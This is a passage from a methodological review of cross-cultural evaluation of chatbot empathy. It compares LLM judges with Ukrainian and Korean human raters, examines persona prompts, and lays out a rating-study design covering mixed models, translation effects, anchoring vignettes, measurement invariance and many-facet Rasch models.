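This also makes the correlation of −0.095 hard to interpret, because it combines both languages. Even if the panel ranked the replies fairly well within each language, scoring all the English ones too low and all the Ukrainian ones too high could bring the combined correlation down to zero. Something like this may have happened, since the panel and the human put the three models' Ukrainian replies in the same order for both empathy and cultural grounding, with DeepSeek first and Llama last. Separate correlations for each language would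 help show whether the panel can't recognise cultural grounding or just uses the scale differently in each language.

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) also found that an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave higher average scores than the human annotator on every measure. The scores covered 1,238 answers to questions about Igbo culture in Nigeria.

Chorna acknowledges that using a single annotator is a limitation. If this rater was as inconsistent as individual raters in the counselling study described earlier, with an ICC of 0.32, even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with the rater's at only about √0.32, or 0.57. That is well above 0.198, so ordinary noise probably isn't the whole explanation.

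A harder problem is that nobody knows whether other Ukrainians would have given similar scores. Someone who fled Mariupol might want a very different reply about displacement than someone who has always lived in Lviv. The rater may also have noticed stilted phrasing more readily in their first language than in English, which would exaggerate the drop in scores from English to Ukrainian. But they weren't stricter about everything in Ukrainian, since DeepSeek's replies scored at least as well in Ukrainian as in English.

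The scale may have lowered the empathy scores. Its anchors describe all three qualities together, so a 4 requires "natural idioms and collocations" as well as meaningful reassurance. A rater who followed the anchors closely would take points off a kind reply for awkward Ukrainian.

### Replies in Korean

Lee and colleagues had four human raters, and their LLM judge did better. Their Korean Empathetic Dialogues benchmark has 1,360 conversations. They adapted 1,280 from English and wrote the other 80 themselves, about *jeong* and *han*. Five models wrote replies, and four native Koreans aged 25 to 29 scored them from 1 to 5 with the same rubric as the LLM judge, GPT-4o. These are the human averages for two of the five scales:

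| | Emotional reactions | Cultural appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.80 | 2.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.33 | 2.04 |
| Qwen2 7B | 2.25 | 2.14 |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 3.34 | 3.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.41 | 4.64 |

GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation of 0.649 with the Korean panel's average. That average, with an ICC of 0.884, was more reliable than the single Ukrainian rater's scores. The Spearman-Brown formula gives an ICC of about 0.66 for one Korean rater, so GPT-4o's correlation with one such rater would be roughly 0.649 × √(0.66 / 0.884), or 0.56. Having several raters therefore explains only a small part of the difference between the two studies.

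The Korean replies may have been easier to rank because Claude's were far better than Mistral's. A judge that assessed only fluency could get much of the order right. The rubric for cultural appropriateness also includes grammar, so fluency directly affects that score. Calculating the correlation separately for each model's replies would be a stricter test.

Lee and colleagues' main conclusion is that models have a "cultural empathy gap", because the four smaller models' replies scored lower on the Korean conversations than on the English originals. But the human raters scored only the Korean replies, so that comparison relies entirely on GPT-4o's scores. If GPT-4o undervalues Korean ways of showing care, it would score the Korean replies lower even if they were just as good.

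A task that didn't need a judge provides better evidence of a gap. The five models picked the emotion in each conversation from a list, with the researchers' own labels as the answer key. For the 32 emotions in both sets, average accuracy fell from 36.8% in English to 32.7% in Korean. The researchers acknowledge that this could come from weaker Korean as well as from weaker knowledge of the culture.

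Human raters scored EXAONE, made by the Korean company LG, much higher than other models of its size. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its Korean training data, and argue that language skill can't be the reason because the models are similarly large. That argument isn't convincing, since a model trained on far more Korean should also write better Korean. Claude's score of 4.64 is good evidence that a general-purpose model can write replies that young Koreans find appropriate. But Claude wasn't one of the judges, and a model that writes good replies may still be bad at scoring replies written by others.

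### Telling a model where it comes from

If a model defaults to American norms, researchers can tell it to answer as someone from another country. This instruction is called a persona.

*Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026) varied both the writer's country and the country of the persona the model adopted, much as the face studies varied the countries of both the person photographed and the rater. It used 5,250 descriptions of emotional events by people from 15 countries, mostly students, collected in the 1990s. Six models (GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude, Mistral, Qwen2 and DeepSeek) read each description as a person from each of the 15 countries and chose, from a list of seven, the main emotion that person would feel. An answer counted as correct if it matched the emotion the writer had reported.

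These are some of GPT-4o's results:

| Writer's country | Accuracy with a persona from that country | Average accuracy over all 15 personas |
|---|---|---|
| China | 67% | 62% |
| Austria | 81% | 80% |
| United States | 72% | 73% |
| Finland | 71% | 73% |
| Brazil | 75% | 77% |

China is the only country where matching the persona to the writer raised accuracy by more than about a percentage point. Averaged over all 15 countries, accuracy was 74.1% with a matching persona and 73.9% overall. Accuracy varied far more with the writer's country, from an average of 62% for China to 80% for Austria and Malawi. Other models also did badly on the Chinese events, whatever persona they had.

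This doesn't prove that personas are useless. The events were all translated into English, which may have removed phrases only an insider would understand. The question was also how the persona would feel, which may reasonably differ from how the writer felt. People from the same 15 countries didn't do the task, so there is no figure for how much better a real Brazilian reader would do with Brazilian writers. Studies of human readers suggest that this advantage can be small.

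Bhattacharyya and colleagues could compare their models' answers with those people had given to the same questions in an earlier study. The six models were DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Phi 4, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 32B. Each answered as a European American, a Mexican and a Chilean, rating from 1 to 6 how strongly it would express various emotions in four everyday situations.

The European Americans expressed emotions that set a person apart, such as pride, more strongly than emotions that connect people, such as friendliness. The Latin Americans did the opposite. All six models rated the connecting emotions higher for every persona, which matches the Latin American pattern but reverses the European American one. This is surprising because models have presumably seen more text by European Americans than by Mexicans or Chileans. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that training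 models to be agreeable may have made them overstate friendly feelings.

The models also gave much less varied answers than people did. The researchers measured this with:

effective number of answers = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of answers at each point on the scale. The result is 6 if all six points are equally common and 1 if every answer is the same. It was 4.9 for European Americans but averaged only 2.8 for the models, even though each model answered every question 190 times. Making the models' output more random didn't reliably bring their answers closer to people's.

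### Why a persona can't replace a rater

A rater from Santiago is useful partly because they can surprise the researchers, for example by disliking a reply that everyone expected Chileans to like. A model given a Chilean persona can only apply what it has already learned about Chileans, and if that is wrong, asking it again won't reveal the mistake.

Collecting 190 answers from one persona is also not like asking 190 people. If the model nearly always gives a reply a 4, its scores won't show whether some readers love the reply and others find it intrusive. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) likewise notes that persona prompts capture only part of the variation between people.

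Using several models with the same persona doesn't solve this. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' data, the models' ratings correlated at 0.72 with each other but at 0.47 with people's, so a panel of models given a Chilean persona could agree on ratings that Chileans wouldn't give.

A person from the wrong country might be a better stand-in for a local annotator than a model would be. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), models answered opinion questions from the point of view of 15 countries. On average, the distance between a model's answers and people's was 6.1 times the distance between people from different countries. A second prompting method reduced this to 1.9 times. The study measured opinions rather than empathy ratings, so it is only a reason to test the idea.

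### Would fuller instructions close the gap?

"You are a person from Chile" is arguably too little instruction for an LLM judge. Human raters get guidelines and examples, so a judge given a proper description of local norms might do much better.

Even short prompts sometimes help. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compares models' answers with national scores on Hofstede's dimensions, which are well-known measures of cultural values. Its published totals show that naming the country reduced the distance from the national scores by 14% for GPT-5, 11% for Claude Opus 4 and 24% for DeepSeek-V3.1, but increased it by 38% for Llama 3.1. With all the models combined, the prompt brought answers closer to the national scores for Japan and India but moved them further away for France and Iran. A researcher would need answers from French people to find out that the prompt had made the results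 for France worse.

Lee and colleagues tested whether explaining a concept helps models recognize it. When models saw only the words *jeong* and *han* in a list of 34 emotions, they almost never picked them for the conversations written to express them. With definitions from a Korean dictionary, average accuracy rose to 17.7% for *jeong* and 13.5% for *han*. Lee and colleagues take these low figures as a sign that prompts can't supply cultural understanding. But the models averaged 29% across all the Korean conversations, and the list of options was long, so much of the difficulty comes from the task. A dictionary definition is also a poor way to learn what *jeong* is, even for a person. It would help to know how often Korean readers choose the intended word, and whether a few example conversations work better than a definition.

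Models' answers also depend on how the question is asked. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked models directly which group would be more expressive, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and DeepSeek picked the Latin Americans 74 to 86% of the time, which matches the human data. None of the three had shown this pattern when rating each emotion on a scale. A judge may therefore have correct information about a culture and not use it when giving scores. Asking it to choose between two replies might bring out more of that information, although the forced choice didn't correct most models' mistake about European Americans and friendly emotions.

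The language of the instructions should also be tested, even where Spanish seems the natural choice, as in judging Mexican replies. The models' answers were closer to those of Mexican and Chilean participants when the prompts were in English than when they were in Spanish.

More cultural detail can also make a judge rely on stereotypes. In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash the same emotional events but varied the user's age, gender and culture. When the user came from a "Confucian" culture, the models attributed less anger to the event, which contradicted the study's human comparison data. The words most typical of Llama's replies to these users included "filial" and "piety". A judge that associates Chinese writers with little anger could score the distress in an angry post too low when told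 that the writer is Chinese.

A more promising approach is to copy what worked in English, where Kumar and colleagues gave their judges examples that experts had scored. Replies scored by Ukrainian readers would give a judge much more specific information than the name of a country. To check whether the judge had learned from them, researchers would need Ukrainian readers to score other replies that it hadn't seen. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set of this kind to find mistakes that judges share.

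The tests also need repeating with newer judges, because SPLIT's newest was Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the Korean study used GPT-4o, both well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer judges may be much better at picking up nuance in Ukrainian. But the errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 are highly correlated, which is a reason to compare them with Ukrainian readers and not just with each other.

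## How can a study make scores comparable across cultures?

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot supports Egyptian users as well as German ones. They could start by recruiting 60 adults in each country to write, in their own language, about something troubling them. Half the writers in each country write about family and half about work or study. The two groups also have similar ages and numbers of men and women, so fewer things besides culture differ between them. The chatbot answers each post, and the writer scores how understood the reply made them feel.

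Reddit posts would be cheaper than recruiting people to write, but researchers can rarely question the posters, so they couldn't check which group of raters agreed with the recipient about a reply. However, people recruited to write are seldom in a crisis, and researchers need a plan for helping those who are.

Twenty raters from each country then work alone, scoring posts for distress and replies for empathy, both from 1 to 7. They score a post's distress before they see the reply.

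### Who rates what

In a crossed design, raters from every culture score the texts from every culture. Here, 40 people would each score 120 replies. At 90 seconds for each post and reply, each person would need three hours, and raters get careless when they are tired.

A linked design takes less time because each rater scores 72 replies instead of 120. All 40 raters score the same 24 replies, 12 from each country, and ten raters from each country score each of the other 96. The shared replies let researchers distinguish a strict rater who happened to get good replies from a lenient one who got bad ones.

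A small overlap in what raters score can be enough to compare their strictness. In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes describes a writing test with 18 raters, one of whom marked two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles. Without that person, the raters would have formed three separate groups, with no way to compare strictness between them. A small overlap does make estimates less precise. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, recommend that all raters score the same linking set if most items get only one rating. Having two raters score every item gave even more precise estimates.

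The Winsteps manual suggests testing the plan on made-up ratings before collecting real ones. A gap in the links is easy to fix at that stage by giving a few replies to different raters.

### What each term shows

The main analysis is a mixed model, a regression that estimates general effects, such as that of a rater's country, while letting each rater and each reply have their own starting point:

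score = average + aT + bR + cS + rater + reply + noise

- T is ½ for replies to Egyptian posters and −½ for replies to German ones.
- R is ½ for Egyptian raters and −½ for German ones.
- S is ½ if the rater and poster share a culture and −½ if they don't. This is the interaction between text culture and rater culture.

Suppose the average empathy scores are:

| | Egyptian raters | German raters |
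|---|---|---|
| Replies to Egyptian posters | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Replies to German posters | 4.8 | 4.2 |

The terms then answer different questions:

| Term | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text culture (a) | Do replies to Egyptian posters score higher, whoever rates them? | 0.4 |
| Rater culture (b) | Do Egyptian raters give higher scores, whatever they rate? | 0.8 |
| Interaction (c) | Does a reply score higher when the rater and poster share a culture? | 0.2 |
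| Individual raters | How much do raters from the same country differ in generosity? | A standard deviation |
| Individual replies | How much do replies to posters from the same country differ? | A standard deviation |

If each group had rated only its own culture's replies, the researchers would have found a gap of 1.2 points (5.4 versus 4.2). Differences between the raters account for two-thirds of that gap.

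The interaction doesn't show why people score replies to their compatriots higher. They may understand those replies better or favour them. If Egyptian raters' scores follow the Egyptian writers' scores more closely than German raters' scores do, better understanding is the more likely explanation.

Including a term for each participant in the statistical model prevents false confidence in the results. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), each participant gave 36 ratings, which are much weaker evidence than single ratings from 36 people. The researchers therefore accepted a result from their simpler analysis only if it also held in a model with terms for each participant and each song.

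A basic mixed model still assumes that all Germans react to Egyptian posts in the same way. Researchers can relax this assumption by adding a random slope, which lets the effect of the text's culture differ from rater to rater. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of how people label offensive language, gives annotators different starting points but no random slopes. In a cross-cultural study, leaving out random slopes can make the interaction between rater culture and text culture look more certain than it is.

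The model can also treat scores as ordered steps instead of assuming that the distance from 1 to 2 equals the distance from 6 to 7. *Be My Cheese?* (2026) does this for 13,125 ratings of how well language models translated culturally specific text. Ratings varied much more between passages than between annotators (standard deviations of 1.76 and 0.70). Ratings of relationship advice, however, varied more between raters than between texts. Because the balance differs between tasks, a pilot is the safest way to decide how many raters and texts to use.

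Raters accounted for 30% of the variation in scores for relationship advice. If the same holds elsewhere, chance would typically move the rater-culture effect by √(0.30 × (1/20 + 1/20)), or 0.17 standard deviations, with 20 raters per country, and by 0.45 with three. Adding more replies would not reduce this error. Collecting demographic information about the raters also helps little. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), it reduced the unexplained variation between raters of AI safety by only about 5% on average.

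### How translation can undo the design

Most of the German raters can't read Arabic, and most of the Egyptian raters can't read German. If the researchers translate the texts, in-culture raters will read originals and out-of-culture raters will read translations. Any difference in ratings caused by the translation will then look like an effect of sharing a culture.

Suppose culture makes no difference, but every translated reply sounds stiff and scores 0.2 points lower as a result. The estimated interaction will be 0.2, as in the example above. If only the Arabic-to-German translation is poor and it lowers scores by 0.4 points, the estimated interaction will again be 0.2. Replies to Egyptian posters will also look 0.2 points worse than they are, and Egyptian raters will look 0.2 points more generous than they are.

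One solution is for everybody to read a translation into a third language, such as the English versions that Turdubaeva and Lee used. This treats the groups equally, but the translation loses linguistic nuance.

Bilingual raters could read all the originals. But an Egyptian who reads German well has probably spent time with Germans or German media, and may judge replies differently from an Egyptian who hasn't.

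For this study, the most practical check is to translate the 24 shared replies into the other language and back again. In each country, some extra raters score the originals and others score the round-trip versions. If Egyptians score the round-trip versions 0.2 points lower than the originals, translation could explain an interaction of that size. The estimate is rough because the round trip involves two translations, and the second may restore an idiom that the first lost.

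### How many raters does each reply need?

The Spearman-Brown formula, used earlier to find the reliability of an average, can also show how many raters an average needs. If one rater's scores have a reliability of r, an average with a reliability of R needs k raters:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

In *What Users Cannot See*, the reliability of a single lay reader was 0.29 for how soothing a reply was and 0.08 for how far it endorsed the person's view of events. For an average with a reliability of 0.80:

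- Soothing: 0.80 × 0.71 / (0.29 × 0.20) = 9.8, so about 10 raters.
- Endorsing: 0.80 × 0.92 / (0.08 × 0.20) = 46 raters.

Ten raters from each country are therefore about enough if empathy is as easy to rate as soothing. For endorsement, ten lay readers would reach a reliability of only 0.47. Trained annotators would be a better choice, because the two in that study had a kappa of 0.40. If one annotator's reliability is roughly the same, six would be enough.

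Adding more raters from the same culture doesn't remove a norm they all share. If Germans rate half a point more strictly than Egyptians, the average score from a thousand Germans will still be about half a point lower. Researchers should therefore calculate a separate average for each country, since a pooled average would hide the difference.

### Anchoring vignettes

The rater-culture term shows that Egyptians gave higher scores, but not whether they liked the replies more or just used higher numbers. Anchoring vignettes can sometimes separate these explanations. They are fixed examples that everyone scores on the same scale as the real material, so that researchers can see what each person means by a 4.

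King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported having more say, although Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office. Respondents also rated how much say five fictional people had, including Moses, who can't vote and "suffers in silence". About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say lower than Moses's. When the researchers compared each person's self-rating with that person's ratings of the fictional people, Mexico ranked above China.

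For a distress scale, the vignettes could be three short messages:

- **Mild:** "I missed the last train on Friday and had to pay for a taxi. I was cross for an hour, then slept fine."
- **Moderate:** "I've argued with my brother every week since spring. I wake at four most nights, but I get to work and still see friends."
- **Severe:** "I've slept about three hours a night since June. I've stopped going to work, and I only eat when my sister brings food."

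Suppose a rater in Munich and a rater in Cairo both give a real post a 4. A simplified formula from King and colleagues shows where each of them places it between the mild vignette (0) and the severe one (1):

position = (post − mild) / (severe − mild)

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Real post | Position of the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | (4 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.50 |
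| Cairo | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75 |

The rater in Munich thinks the post is as distressed as the moderate vignette, while the rater in Cairo thinks it is halfway between moderate and severe, so they disagree even though they seemed to agree. King and colleagues also offer a simpler method that uses only the order of the scores, and it leads to the same conclusion here. It wouldn't work well on CultureCare's three-step distress scale, because three vignettes could occupy all three steps.

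This adjustment relies on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale in the same way for vignettes as for real posts. This would fail if raters recognised the vignettes as invented and scored them more harshly, so it is safer to mix the vignettes in with the real posts.

Vignette equivalence means that everyone sees the same amount of distress in a vignette. It would fail if, for example, someone in Munich thought that a man who eats only when his sister brings food can no longer cope, while someone in Cairo thought that his family is looking after him. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues, 2015) gives a similar example from health surveys. A yearly visit to the doctor may suggest good health in a rich country, where it is probably a check-up, and poor health in a country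 where people go only when they are ill.

A test of widely used health vignettes on 52,388 people in ten countries found substantial violations of vignette equivalence, both between countries and between social classes. The evidence on response consistency was more encouraging. *Slipping anchor?* (2011) rejected both assumptions for older people in England who rated their mobility and thinking.

If equivalence fails, the adjustment can create a false difference. Suppose the raters in Munich and Cairo use the scale identically, but the rater in Cairo sees one point less distress in each vignette. They would still give the scores in the table. The two 4s would mean the same thing, but the adjustment would treat them as different.

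The test in *Slipping anchor?* wouldn't detect this mistake, because it checks whether groups see the same distance between vignettes, and the distance from mild to severe is four points for both raters. It would detect a misunderstanding that affected only the message about the sister.

Vignettes are even riskier for empathy. If researchers used an offer to cook dinner as an anchor, and Egyptians scored it higher because they found it kinder, the adjustment would lower their other scores as if they were generous scorers. Anchors work better when researchers know the right answer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), LLM judges scored answers that were known to be right or wrong. On a five-point scale, the average gap between right and wrong answers was 1.59 points, and 3.30 when the judges also had the correct answer. The comparison showed how poorly the judges had separated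 the answers without it, but researchers can't run the same check on comforting replies because nobody has an answer key for them.

In this study, I would use vignettes only for distress, publish the scores with and without the adjustment, and ask a few raters from each country to explain how they understood each vignette. That would add perhaps ten minutes per rater, plus the interviews.

### Does each question work the same way in both groups?

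Some instruments have several questions, such as whether a reply would make someone feel understood, accepted and cared for. A test of measurement invariance checks whether the answers relate to perceived empathy in the same way in each group:

answer = starting point + strength × perceived empathy + noise

Researchers usually test three things in order:

1. **Configural invariance:** the same questions belong together in both groups. The trait-empathy questionnaire on which Chinese speakers' answers combined understanding and concern might fail here.
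2. **Metric invariance:** each question has the same strength, so a rise in perceived empathy raises the answers equally in both groups.
3. **Scalar invariance:** each question also has the same starting point, so people who perceive the same empathy give the same answer on average.

Comparing the groups' averages requires all three. Suppose Egyptians and Germans perceive the same empathy in a reply, but Egyptians score it a point higher on "offers support" because they count an invitation to dinner as support. Researchers could drop that question or allow its starting point to differ between the groups.

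The test finds questions that behave differently from the others, but if Egyptians score every question a point higher, the result looks the same as if they really perceived more empathy. It also needs several questions per reply, so rating takes longer and researchers can't run it on a single empathy score.

### Many-facet Rasch models

A many-facet Rasch model estimates the quality of the replies, the difficulty of the questions and the strictness of the raters together. The Council of Europe chapter gives the formula:

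ln(Pk / Pk−1) = θ − β − α − τk

- Pk is the probability that a reply gets the score k, and Pk−1 the probability that it gets one point less.
- θ is how empathic the reply is.
- β is how hard it is to score highly on the question.
- α is how strict the rater is.
- τk is how hard it is to get from a score of k − 1 to k.

The units are logits, or logarithms of odds. If the right-hand side is 1, the odds of the higher score are 2.7 to 1, so a rater choosing between a 4 and a 5 would give the 5 about 73% of the time. A rater who is one logit stricter would give it 50% of the time. The model can estimate a "fair score", the score that a rater of average strictness would have given.

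Average strictness depends on who the raters are, so with 30 Germans and 10 Egyptians, a fair score would mostly reflect German standards. The model also gives each rater a single level of strictness, which poorly describes someone who rates intrusive questions harshly but practical help generously. Researchers can add an interaction between raters and types of reply, but they will then need more ratings.

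A Rasch model overlaps with much of the mixed model, so the main reason to add one is that it can show whether the scale itself works. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine LLMs rated social media comments on ten questions about hate speech. For the question about violence, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758, but the steps of the scale were out of order, so a higher answer didn't always require a more violent comment. Merging steps can fix this. An empathy scale could have the same fault in only one language if, for example, the translations of "quite" and "very" are too close in meaning.

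The model can include LLM judges too, but their ratings may shift the scale away from the one based on human ratings. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) avoids this by fitting separate models to human and LLM ratings of text summaries. Sachdeva and Boudol found that more capable LLMs tended to be stricter (a correlation of 0.52 across 33 models). Researchers who switch to a newer judge halfway through a study should therefore use it to rescore the earlier replies.

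### Observable acts or overall impressions?

The communication experts described earlier agreed more on some visible acts than on a single score for empathy. A study might therefore replace the empathy question with a checklist of whether the reply asks about feelings, validates them, or offers practical help.

But a checklist can build in one culture's idea of support, as some empathy anchors do. If asking about feelings earns a point and offering dinner earns none, Egyptian and German raters could agree almost perfectly on scores that make little sense to the Egyptians.

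It is better to collect both kinds of rating separately. Two trained coders can record the acts, while the 40 raters give only their overall impressions. The researchers can then estimate how much each act changes each group's scores. If an offer of practical help raises Egyptian raters' scores by 0.8 points and German raters' by 0.2, that is good evidence of different norms, since a habit of giving high scores would raise scores for replies both with and without the offer. *Who and What?* uses the same kind of analysis and finds that the number of hateful words in a text affected older annotators' labels more than younger ones'.

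The replies need to vary for this to work. In *What Users Cannot See*, each of the three soothing behaviours appeared in 80 to 93% of GPT-5.6's replies. When so few replies lack a behaviour, it is hard to tell how much that behaviour affects the scores. Researchers could ask the chatbot for some replies that offer help without naming any feelings, though these would be less typical of what users see.

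### Should raters share one standard?

Many researchers treat disagreement between raters as a fault and train them until they apply the same standard. This makes sense for a helpline that uses distress scores to decide whom to call first, because a person's place in the queue shouldn't depend on who does the scoring.

According to the Council of Europe chapter, training can make individual raters more consistent, but even rigorous training rarely makes them equally strict. In the writing test, the gap between the strictest and most lenient raters was still about a third as large as the gap between the best and worst candidates. The chapter recommends letting raters keep their own level of strictness, as long as they apply it consistently, and adjusting the scores for it afterwards.

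Other researchers want to keep the disagreement because it may show that a text supports several readings. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Öhman and Koufakou, 2026) describes a sentence that one annotator labelled as anticipation and fear, while another left the main categories blank and wrote "pessimism". An agreement coefficient would count this as a disagreement, though the two readings are close.

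Some apparent disagreement comes from missing data. One annotator left most of *The Old Man and the Sea* blank. Öhman and Koufakou found that this annotator's agreement with the other two, measured by F1, was about 0.08 when blanks counted as answers, but between 0.38 and 0.40 on the sentences the annotator had labelled.

Combining scores also involves a choice about whose views count. If 30 Germans and ten Egyptians vote on whether a reply is empathic, the Germans can outvote the Egyptians every time. Reporting that 25% of raters disagreed is better, but Öhman and colleagues point out that vote shares still lose information about individual annotators. In this example, readers couldn't tell that the 25% were all Egyptian.

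How a study should train its raters depends on what they are rating. It is reasonable to train coders to agree on whether a reply contains an offer of help, because that question has a fairly clear answer. But whether the reply feels kind may have different answers in Cairo and Munich, so raters should be taught how to use the form, but not what score to give a reply.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a cross-cultural comparison:

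- how many raters there were in each group, how the researchers chose them, and their country, languages, time spent abroad, age, gender and training
- which raters scored which texts, and whether they read originals or translations
- the exact questions, anchors and vignettes in every language
- whether raters worked independently, and whether the scores come from before or after any discussion
- average scores for every combination of text culture and rater culture, with confidence intervals
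- the reliability of one rater and of the average, separately for each group
- how the researchers combined scores and treated blanks
- each rater's individual scores, without names, if the raters and writers have agreed to share them

Individual scores are useful long after a study ends. The 1998 reanalysis of the American and Japanese face ratings, for example, used scores that the original analysis had left out.
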